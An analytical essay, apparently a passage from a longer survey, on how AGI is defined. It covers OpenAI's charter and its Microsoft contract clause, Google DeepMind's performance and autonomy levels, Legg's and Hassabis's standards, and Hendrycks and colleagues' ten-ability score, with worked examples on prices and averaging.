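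A high score on the games is therefore weak evidence that a model can do paid work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that Astra's results do not show whether it meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is about economically valuable work. OpenAI highlighted the 99.9% score when it announced the model but reported no result on GDPval, a test built from professional tasks.

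## OpenAI's economic definition and its contract with Microsoft

OpenAI's best-known definition of AGI is in its April 2018 charter. There, OpenAI gives its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The meaning of the term later also mattered financially, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which has invested more than $13 billion in the company, gave Microsoft different rights before and after AGI.

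### What the charter requires

The words "highly autonomous" exclude a system that does good work only under close supervision. If a lawyer has to plan the case, hand over one document at a time and check every result, the system is a tool, however good its drafts are. OpenAI doesn't specify how much autonomy is enough, or whether it means what a system could do alone or what its owner allows. A bank might insist that an employee approve every payment an AI system makes, even if the system would make fewer mistakes on its own. The charter mentions influence over "AGI's deployment", which suggests that AGI could exist before anyone puts it to use, and so that OpenAI may mean what a system could do.

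OpenAI's definition uses the plural "systems", so a large collection of specialized machines could qualify together even if none of them is general. The same is true of AI Impacts' version of high-level machine intelligence.

OpenAI's charter doesn't specify which humans the systems must "outperform". An AI radiologist might do better than the average radiologist but worse than the best one. The standard may also rise as people get better tools. A radiologist who uses AI might do better than either the AI or an unaided colleague, in which case it matters whether the comparison includes people who use AI. The charter doesn't mention cost either, so it is unclear whether a system outperforms a translator if its translations are better but cost twice as much.

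The hardest phrase to interpret is "most economically valuable work". "Economically valuable" could exclude activities nobody would pay for, such as doing a crossword, so that "most" refers to a majority of the remaining tasks, jobs or hours. Or work could count in proportion to its value, so that an hour of surgery counts for more than an hour of filing. OpenAI doesn't say who would judge that value. Wages are the obvious measure, but they leave out unpaid work, so looking after a child would count only when someone is paid to do it.

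The charter's definition seems to include physical work, because people pay for roofing and cleaning. But Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's definition as a system that can do most "economically-valuable cognitive tasks as well or better than a human". This is much easier to satisfy, since it leaves out physical work and autonomy and accepts a machine that only equals people. How much the omission of physical work matters depends on whether jobs are counted equally or weighted by economic value. A machine that can't do physical work would miss a great many jobs, but it might still cover most of the value through well-paid desk work.

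Unlike OpenAI's AGI, Müller and Bostrom's high-level machine intelligence has to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Suppose an economy has ten professions of equal size, and the four best-paid earn 60% of all wages. If value is measured by wages, a machine that outperforms people in those four and is useless in the other six could be AGI under the charter, but it isn't high-level machine intelligence. A machine that exactly equals the typical worker in all ten meets Müller and Bostrom's definition but not OpenAI's. Müller and Bostrom also don't explicitly require autonomy, though a machine could hardly practice a profession if someone had to direct its every step.

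### When automated work loses its price

Weighting work by its economic value creates a further problem, because the price of work depends partly on whether machines can do it. Suppose people in a small country spend $60 million a year on office work and $40 million on physical work. A new AI system outperforms people at all of the office work and none of the physical work, so it passes OpenAI's test with 60% of the value. Then several companies start selling similar systems, and competition cuts the price of office work by 80%.

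| | Office work | Physical work | Share the machine does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price falls | $60 million | $40 million | 60% |
| After it falls by 80% | $12 million | $40 million | 23% |
| After it falls and people buy twice as much office work | $24 million | $40 million | 37.5% |

The machine no longer counts as AGI under this definition, although it can do everything it did before. People would have to buy more than three times as much office work as before to keep office work's share above half. Wages for physical work might also rise as the country gets richer, which would reduce that share further.

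Even if the machine counts as AGI because it qualified on the day it went on sale, the choice of prices still matters when AI takes over work gradually, as it usually does. Suppose there are five kinds of work worth $20 million each, and AI masters them one at a time, with the price of each falling by 80% before AI masters the next. At the original prices, AI's share passes half when it masters the third kind, reaching 60%. At current prices, its share at that point is only 41%, and it doesn't pass half until AI masters the fourth.

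The simplest fix is to keep using prices from before the automation, perhaps those of 2018, when OpenAI published the charter. But 2018 prices don't cover work that didn't exist then, and the longer the test stayed in use, the less it would resemble the real economy. Counting the hours people work is no better, because office workers who lost their jobs would move into physical work or stop working, until people were paid only for work at which the machine didn't outperform them.

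### The AGI clause

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion. OpenAI said it would cover its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Willison (2026) writes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that, under the partnership's terms, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. According to Fortune, OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI.

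The clause let OpenAI end Microsoft's rights by interpreting a very loose phrase. Some Microsoft executives considered it "arbitrary and unenforceable", according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized by Futurism, but Microsoft agreed to it because the company was so far behind in AI in 2019. According to the same reporting, OpenAI executives discussed whether to declare AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Such an agent seems unlikely to have met the charter's definition by itself, since programming is a small part of paid work.

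In 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion, the two companies added a definition of "sufficient AGI" based on profit. OpenAI's board could determine that the company had reached it once its AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's share of that maximum was $92 billion at the time. The better-known figure of about $100 billion, from documents The Information reported on in December 2024, is the total for OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft. The accounts differ on whether the profit test replaced the older standard. In The Information's version, which Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had systems that could generate these profits, while The Decoder describes the test as an addition to the original clause.

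In either version, the AI only had to be capable of earning the money. Microsoft also had to approve the method for deciding whether it was, which limited OpenAI's freedom to declare success.

A profit threshold is easier to write into a contract than "most economically valuable work", but it measures earnings rather than the range of work a system can do. A narrow system that designed a few extremely successful drugs might earn $100 billion, while a system that could do every job in the economy might earn very little if a competitor sold an equally good one at cost. The result of the profit test, like that of the charter's definition, can therefore change with prices even if the AI stays the same.

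### The expert panel and the changes of 2026

The companies signed a new agreement on October 28, 2025, as part of a restructuring that left Microsoft with about 27% of OpenAI. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft also had less to lose from a declaration, because it kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. In its announcement, OpenAI (2025) listed what would still depend on AGI:

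- Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its cloud service Azure would remain the only one offering developers direct access to the models, until AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The earlier contract had barred it from doing so until 2030, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by The Decoder.

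The panel dealt with the conflict of interest in letting OpenAI judge itself. But the announcement didn't define AGI, so what the experts were supposed to judge is less clear. On February 27, 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and partners, the two companies issued a joint statement to reassure people that their relationship hadn't changed. According to the copy Microsoft posted, the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it also remained the same.

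Two months later, on April 27, the companies separated the payments from AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to OpenAI's announcement (OpenAI, 2026). The rate is still 20% of revenue, as *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports, but there is now an undisclosed cap on the total. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can offer all its products through any cloud provider.

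The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from its wording about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and Field reached the same conclusion in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*. Brockman confirmed this in September, telling reporters that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", according to Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts the April amendment as at least the third since the start of 2025. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported another revision in late July. This may be the same amendment, because the main change Malik describes is the end of Microsoft's exclusive access, which the companies had already announced in April.

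OpenAI said it made the April change for simplicity, flexibility and greater predictability for both companies. These reasons are plausible, since payments that stop in 2030 are easier to plan around than payments that stop whenever a panel decides that an event with no public definition has occurred.

### How OpenAI's leaders use the term

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been playing down AGI for some time before this. In late 2024 he guessed that it would arrive sooner than most people think and "matter much less". Heath's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* contrasts this remark with OpenAI's earlier claim that AGI could "elevate humanity". In January 2025 Altman told Bloomberg that AGI had "become a very sloppy term", as PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reports. He preferred the company's five levels of progress because they gave a more specific idea of where AI stood than asking whether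 something was AGI.

In August 2025, when CNBC asked him about GPT-5, Sam Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". His reason was that the pace of progress makes the concept harder to define, according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI, is 'not a super* (2025). That autumn, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, adopted a different goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They preferred this to trying to "satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI", according to The Decoder.

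Altman went further on a podcast in late 2025, suggesting that AGI might already have arrived and complaining that "we never defined that", according to Windows Central. The complaint is strange because OpenAI's charter does define AGI, but he may have meant that nobody had made the definition precise enough to use.

OpenAI hasn't kept to one definition either. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, on an OpenAI page about the company, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work or autonomy. In *Our principles*, published the day before the April amendment, Altman (2026) repeats the mission of making sure AGI benefits humanity but doesn't define the term.

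OpenAI's leaders have tended to make bold statements about whether the company has reached AGI and then qualify them. Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* reports that a few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said that AGI still needed "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". In July 2026 he said on a podcast that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*.

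Brockman was bolder when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra that September. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that he told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes this answer along with his admission that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing".

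Reports of the briefing differ on how much Brockman claimed. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), he told reporters that Astra itself qualifies as AGI. Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) explains the term using the charter's definition, and showing that a system meets that definition would require evidence about paid work. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI left its own test of such work out of the launch materials.

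Whether the charter's definition has been met still matters because OpenAI attached a promise to it. If a safety-conscious project that shares its values "comes close to building AGI before we do", OpenAI will stop competing with the project and start helping it. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The promise has lapsed if OpenAI already has AGI, as Brockman believes, because no rival can then build it first. If Astra falls short of the charter's definition, a rival could still trigger the promise.

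### The charge of commercial interest

Siegler argues that AGI has become a marketing term, that Brockman was treating it as one, and that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* says the claim "Welcome to the AGI era" has "a commercial context", since Astra came out before a planned stock market listing. The Decoder similarly criticizes the 2028 research goal for letting Altman replace a definition with whatever performance target he chooses.

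Tech Trenches points to the timing of Brockman's statement, which welcomed the AGI era 129 days after the companies amended their contract. But the amendment removed OpenAI's clearest financial reason to declare AGI. Under the October 2025 terms, a verified declaration would have ended the revenue share, whereas under the April terms OpenAI keeps paying regardless of what it has built. If the company had only wanted to escape the payments, it would have done better to keep the clause and submit Astra to the panel. A more convincing version of the charge is that the amendment let Brockman claim AGI in September without experts checking his claim or Microsoft disputing it in court.

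Microsoft's interest in the definition was opposite to OpenAI's. While Microsoft's rights still depended on AGI, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed companies awarding themselves an AGI milestone and proposed a much harder test, growth of 10% a year in the world economy. Each company favored a standard that suited its position in the contract. This doesn't prove that either was insincere, and Altman's complaint that the term is sloppy is correct whatever his motives. But it is a good reason not to let a company decide whether its own system qualifies as AGI when it profits from the answer.

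OpenAI's leaders now talk more about superintelligence. On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is much easier to calculate than a share of economically valuable work, and it doesn't change when wages do. But it doesn't show which jobs a model can do, and Altman and Brockman didn't propose a score at which the first limit should apply.

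## Definitions by degree

A limit on perplexity would grade AI systems without establishing which grade amounts to AGI. Two better-known schemes grade systems against people. *Position: Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), rates a system by how many skilled adults it outperforms. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), adds up scores for ten mental abilities and counts only a full score as AGI.

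### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues started from nine earlier definitions, including the Turing test and OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from their strengths and weaknesses:

- A definition should concern what a system can do, whatever the mechanism. AGI doesn't have to think the way people do, or be conscious.
- AGI needs skill as well as breadth. A model that will attempt any math problem but often gets the answer wrong isn't there yet.
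- The tasks should be mental, not physical. They should include "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
- The ability to do the tasks is enough, whether or not anyone puts the system to work.
- Tests should resemble things people value in real life, even if a computer can't score them easily.
- A definition should mark stages on the way to AGI, much as engineers rate self-driving cars from Level 0 to Level 5.

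They combined these into a grid with performance on one side and generality on the other. The examples are theirs, from 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
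| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | The protein-folding system AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None yet |

From the Competent level up, testers would compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they would compare its English writing only with that of people literate and fluent in English. This avoids the problem with Müller and Bostrom's "typical human", who can't perform surgery.

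It also makes "Competent AGI" harder to reach than it sounds. A machine at this level would have to do taxes as well as the median tax adviser, read scans as well as the median radiologist, and so on for most mental tasks. No human can do that, since even the median radiologist is a beginner at most other specialties. If the tasks were mostly everyday ones, like planning a trip or writing a complaint, the standard would be much closer to what an ordinary person can do. Morris and colleagues didn't list the tasks, so the level could mean either.

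*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from the same lab, blurs this further. It uses "AGI" for a system roughly as intelligent as "a single human", which it explains as the median human level on most cognitive tasks, or "Competent AGI". This drops the word "skilled", on which the 2023 definition largely depends.

The word "most" is just as loose. Morris and colleagues base a system's level on the minimum it achieves over most tasks, which could mean only 51% of them. In discussing testing, however, they say the required share will probably be very high but not 100%, because individual people are also inconsistent and still count as generally intelligent. They decline to give a figure and leave open whether a system must pass certain tasks, such as learning something new, regardless of how well it does on the rest.

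"Levels of AGI" calls for a benchmark that testers would keep adding tasks to, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do. The paper does not propose a specific benchmark. Under its scheme, showing that a system has not reached a level is easier than showing that it has, because a tester only needs to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

Morris and colleagues still classified the chatbots of September 2023 as "Emerging AGI" overall. They rated them Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple code, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and anything that depended on getting facts right. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) mistakenly reports the overall rating as "Competent" narrow AI, an easy mistake because the grid also lists language models in that cell for the few tasks they did well.

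The name "Emerging AGI" is unfortunate because it lets a company truthfully say it has built a kind of AGI when its system is only a little better than an unskilled person. Morris and colleagues thought the Competent level fitted most earlier uses of "AGI", and in 2023 no public system had reached it. Genewein and colleagues evidently thought this was still true in 2026, since they describe current models as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough".

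The grid can usefully recast some disputes over whether a system is AGI as differences of level. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI, and Morris and colleagues place that claim at the Emerging AGI level. They put Legg's definition at the Competent level, along with a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind cofounder, to give an AI $100,000 and see whether it can make $1 million in a few months. They place the definition in OpenAI's charter at the Virtuoso level, which seems too high. That definition requires systems to "outperform humans" at most valuable work, and a machine slightly better than the typical worker arguably does that.

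The grid has only two columns, and a system that excels at every kind of writing but can do nothing else fits neither column well. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead uses five levels, including one for agents that work across several domains requiring different abilities, such as linguistic, logical and creative ones.

### Autonomy as a separate scale

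OpenAI's charter makes autonomy part of what AGI is. Morris and colleagues treat it as a choice about how people use a system, and grade it separately:

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts of it | Checking grammar |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work when asked | Summarizing a set of documents |
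| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | Training with a chess program |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and a person guides it or does subtasks | Advancing scientific discovery |
| 5: Agent | The AI works by itself | A fully autonomous personal assistant |

More capable systems make higher levels of autonomy practical, but nobody has to use those levels. A school might ban AI from an exam, and a driving examiner might require a car that can't drive itself. The definition therefore still works for the bank that makes an employee approve every payment. The bank's AI system has a low level of autonomy, but its abilities determine its level of AGI.

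Morris and colleagues expected the Agent level to become practical only with Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence. Developers seem to have handed over long tasks well before AI reached that level of general ability. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which AI autonomously found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. However, the 2023 paper requires an Agent to act as people intend without constant oversight and to know when to consult them, and such cases may not meet that condition.

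Aguilera Briones credits the levels with being explicit about autonomy but finds them incomplete as a way to settle a dispute. The percentiles need more detail before anyone can apply them, and there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests. Google DeepMind also remains tied to both decisions. This conflict of interest is milder than the one OpenAI had while it could declare AGI itself, because no contract depends on Google DeepMind's levels.

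### Legg's Minimal AGI and Hassabis's full human range

Legg co-authored the levels paper but now mostly uses a simpler three-point scale. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. Superintelligence comes after that.

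Minimal AGI is easier to reach than Competent AGI on its stricter reading. A machine that can't read a medical scan could still qualify, because most people can't either. But it would have to manage what nearly everyone does without thinking, such as remembering last week's conversation or following what happens in a video. Models that can prove difficult theorems could fail at these tasks.

In the December 2025 interview that The Decoder covered, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later. Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* that on November 25, 2026, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

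Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg and Suleyman, has a much higher standard. He says AGI must have all the cognitive abilities people have, "And I mean all", according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, where he also warns against using AGI as a marketing term. He says today's AI has a "goldfish brain" because it lacks lasting memory, among other things he finds missing.

Hassabis also wants an AGI to be consistent. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes an earlier interview in which he complained that AI systems are very strong at some things and surprisingly weak at others. He added that an AGI should be able to come up with its own scientific hypotheses as well as prove existing ones, and asked whether a machine that plays Go like a champion could have invented Go. The Navier–Stokes result that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 would not meet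 his requirement for original hypotheses, because mathematicians had already posed the question.

Hassabis would test for AGI by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said (*DeepMind CEO*, Asia Business Daily, February 2026).

The 1911 cutoff is needed because ordinary models are trained on many explanations of general relativity, which rules out existing commercial models. Someone would have to train a new one on far less text, and if it failed, it would be hard to tell whether it lacked intelligence or enough data. The training data would also contain part of the answer, because by 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and his first ideas about gravity and acceleration.

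Passing this test would be astonishing, but it wouldn't show that a system has *all* human abilities, because a system that derived general relativity might still be unable to follow a film. Nearly every human would also fail. Hassabis is comparing the machine with humanity as a whole, including its rarest geniuses, while Legg compares it with a typical person in his definition of minimal AGI.

In October 2026, Hassabis said he expected AGI within two to three years. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, puts this at roughly 2028 or 2029. Kanchwala also notes that earlier in the year Hassabis had predicted three to five years, although reports of his earlier forecasts differ.

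The two founders' AGI forecasts are only a year or two apart, but they refer to different events. Legg expects minimal AGI by about the end of 2027, and Hassabis expects AGI a year or two later. Hassabis's AGI is close to Legg's full AGI, since both include inventing new theories. Legg puts full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so if minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Hassabis's current forecast for roughly the same event is therefore one to five years earlier than the one Legg's figures imply.

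Timing may explain part of this. Legg gave his three-to-six-year gap in December 2025 and may have shortened it since. In early 2026, Hassabis gave a window of about 2029 to 2031, which overlaps with Legg's dates for full AGI. So the two men may have largely agreed a year ago and may still. Their definitions account for three to six years of difference, and anyone who ignores them will misjudge which founder is more optimistic.

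Legg and Hassabis can also agree on a definition when they write together. In September 2026 they and James Manyika, a Google executive, launched a platform for essays about AGI. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that in their opening essay the three define AGI as a system with every mental ability the human brain has. This matches Hassabis's standard and what Legg calls full AGI. Someone who read the essay and then saw Legg's 65% could easily assume, wrongly, that the number refers to full AGI.

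### Google DeepMind's cognitive profile

In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers, again including Morris and Legg, proposed the kind of testing that the levels lacked. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* divides human thought into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

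Testers would give a system many tasks for each faculty, preferably secret ones so that developers can't train on them, and have an outside party check the results. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The result is a profile showing what percentage of the people the system beat in each faculty, with no overall score.

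The newer scheme compares systems with a less demanding group than the skilled adults used in the 2023 scheme, but its rule for combining results is stricter. A system can reach the 2023 scheme's Competent level while failing a minority of tasks. In the newer scheme, scoring below the median on a single faculty is a significant weakness and shows that the system can't match the generality of human intelligence.

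Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is a high standard, and a system that met it would be more well-rounded than the typical person. The researchers write that such a system matches at least half of the human sample. This is true for each faculty separately, but the people in that half differ from one faculty to the next. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the actual share would be larger, but still much less than half.

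Tools also complicate testing. The researchers prefer to test the whole system, including any built-in software, because that is what people will use and companies often don't disclose the parts. But if a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer tests its memory. At a minimum, the researchers require that the people in the sample get the same tools. This is sensible and would have prevented some of the confusion over retained reasoning in ARC-AGI-3.

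The new taxonomy also includes motor control as one part of generation, although the 2023 levels did not require physical ability. Whether a language model without a body falls below the median on generation could depend on how testers average the parts.

The researchers found large gaps in existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* therefore came with a public competition to build the missing tests, held on Kaggle, a website for data science contests.

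### The ten-ability score

Hendrycks and colleagues had published scores for particular models five months earlier. They count an AI as AGI if it matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". The group of 33 includes Gary Marcus; Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI; and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of intelligence the definition uses.

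That theory, named Cattell-Horn-Carroll after three psychologists, comes from a century of mental testing and finding which results correlate. Someone who is good at one kind of memory task, for example, is often good at similar ones, so psychologists treat skill at these tasks as a sign of a single broader ability. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

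Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each a weight of 10%. The table shows the scores they gave GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), with a typical task for each ability.

| Ability | Typical task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
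| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a movie from last weekend | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that folds into a given cube | 0% | 4% |
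| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Name the color of an image as fast as possible | 3% | 3% |
| **AGI score** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 lost most of its 43 missing points in areas that get little attention. It lost ten for memory storage, seven for speed, six each for working memory, memory retrieval and vision, and four for hearing. It lost only four for knowledge and reasoning combined, and none for reading, writing and mathematics.

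Much of the celebrated progress since 2025 would therefore hardly change the score. GPT-5 already had the full 10% for mathematics, so a model that proves a famous theorem would score no higher there. The ARC-AGI puzzles fall under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 was three points short of the maximum, so mastering them would add at most three points. By this table, AI could have improved enormously since GPT-5 and still be far from AGI.

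Any model that scores zero on memory storage can reach 90% at best. Whether the leading models of late 2026 score zero may depend on whether notes that software saves for their next session count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of workarounds like this, which they call "capability contortions". They object that feeding a model a huge amount of text in place of a memory takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that build on days or weeks of experience.

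That is a good reason to run the memory tests over several weeks, but not to exclude notes altogether. The tests only involve tasks such as recalling a movie from last weekend or continuing to follow a user's preference without a reminder. If a definition concerns what systems can do, a system that reliably does these things with notes has the ability. It would get the marks under Google DeepMind's framework, which tests the whole system regardless of mechanism.

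Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and invite people to grade models themselves. This leaves developers no fixed exam to train on and lets graders use the best tests available at the time. But two careful graders could give the same model different scores, so a difference of a few points between models is weak evidence that one is more capable.

The test also sets a higher human standard than the definition implies. Sample questions cover the role of Iran's Guardian Council, the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Few people with a degree could answer all three. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a 100% score represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not just a college graduate. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* includes their work among tests that lack a robust comparison with human performance. If a sample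 of well-educated adults took the tests and averaged 80%, it would be hard to argue that a machine needs 100% to match them.

### Whether strengths can make up for a missing ability

Averaging scores lets a system make up for an ability it lacks with high scores on others. A system with full marks on nine of the ten abilities and zero on long-term memory storage would average 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this case, saying that such a system would have a form of "amnesia" and that the total could be misleading. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

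The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, instead of adding them and dividing by ten. A single zero makes the product zero, so the amnesiac system scores 0%. A system with 90% on every ability scores 90% by either method.

| System | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten abilities | 90% | 90% |
| 100% on nine, 10% on memory storage | 91% | 79% |
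| 100% on nine, 1% on memory storage | 90.1% | 63% |
| 100% on nine, 0% on memory storage | 90% | 0% |

The geometric mean fits the word "general" better. An assistant who forgets every client overnight isn't 90% of the way to doing the job, even if she does everything else well. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to agree in principle, because they compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, but their total lets strong abilities make up for weak ones.

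But the geometric mean has odd results too. In the table, the score jumps from 0 to 63% when memory improves from nothing to almost nothing. With this mean, GPT-4 and GPT-5 also both score zero, which hides all the progress between them. Worse, a deaf person might get no marks for auditory processing and so score zero for general intelligence, which is absurd. The ordinary average would take off only 10%, though a deaf person would still fall short of "AGI".

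Deafness and amnesia each leave one ability at zero, but only amnesia seems to threaten generality, because nearly all learning depends on memory. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* similarly notes that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. A formula that treats the ten abilities alike cannot make this distinction, so someone has to decide which abilities are indispensable.

Another approach is to set a minimum for each ability. In *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), a system reaches a level only if it passes a threshold in every family of abilities, and its score for a family is its worst result on any test in that family. This avoids the jump at zero, and the thresholds could differ between abilities, requiring a lot of memory and little hearing, for example. The paper uses "AGI" for a level at which systems keep improving themselves without help, which is much more than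 most definitions require, but the rule works just as well with lower thresholds. Of the three approaches, this one seems to fit the word "general" best, though an ordinary average is more useful for tracking how fast systems are improving.

### Human tests and equal weights

Tests designed for people may not work on machines. Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a short test because human abilities are correlated. An adult who knows a lot of science, for example, can almost certainly reason about an unfamiliar problem too. GPT-4 scored 8 out of 10 for general knowledge and 0 for on-the-spot reasoning, a combination that would be very strange in a person. Morris and colleagues had warned in 2023 that researchers should check whether psychological tests are suitable for computers before using them this way. Machines can also do things that no human test covers, such as sensing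 their surroundings with lasers.

Hendrycks and colleagues have a fair reply to much of this, because they test each ability separately and don't have to assume that a machine with one ability has the others. And if AGI means matching a person, a list of what people can do is the right place to start, even if it leaves out what only machines can do. The objection is stronger against using the score to predict what a system will do at work. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* acknowledges that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

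The equal weights are harder to defend. It isn't obvious that naming colors quickly matters as much as reasoning, and Google DeepMind's researchers don't count speed as a faculty at all, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections. The weight each area of ability gets also depends on how the abilities are divided. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of 16 broad abilities from the theory, with long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability. Hendrycks and colleagues split that ability in two, which gives long-term memory 20% of the score, and they left out physical and sensory abilities such as touch and smell.

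*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but scores generality very differently. It keeps five domains and gives half of the total weight to one of them, sensorimotor ability, because the body is important in human thought, so a system with perfect reasoning and no body would get 50%.

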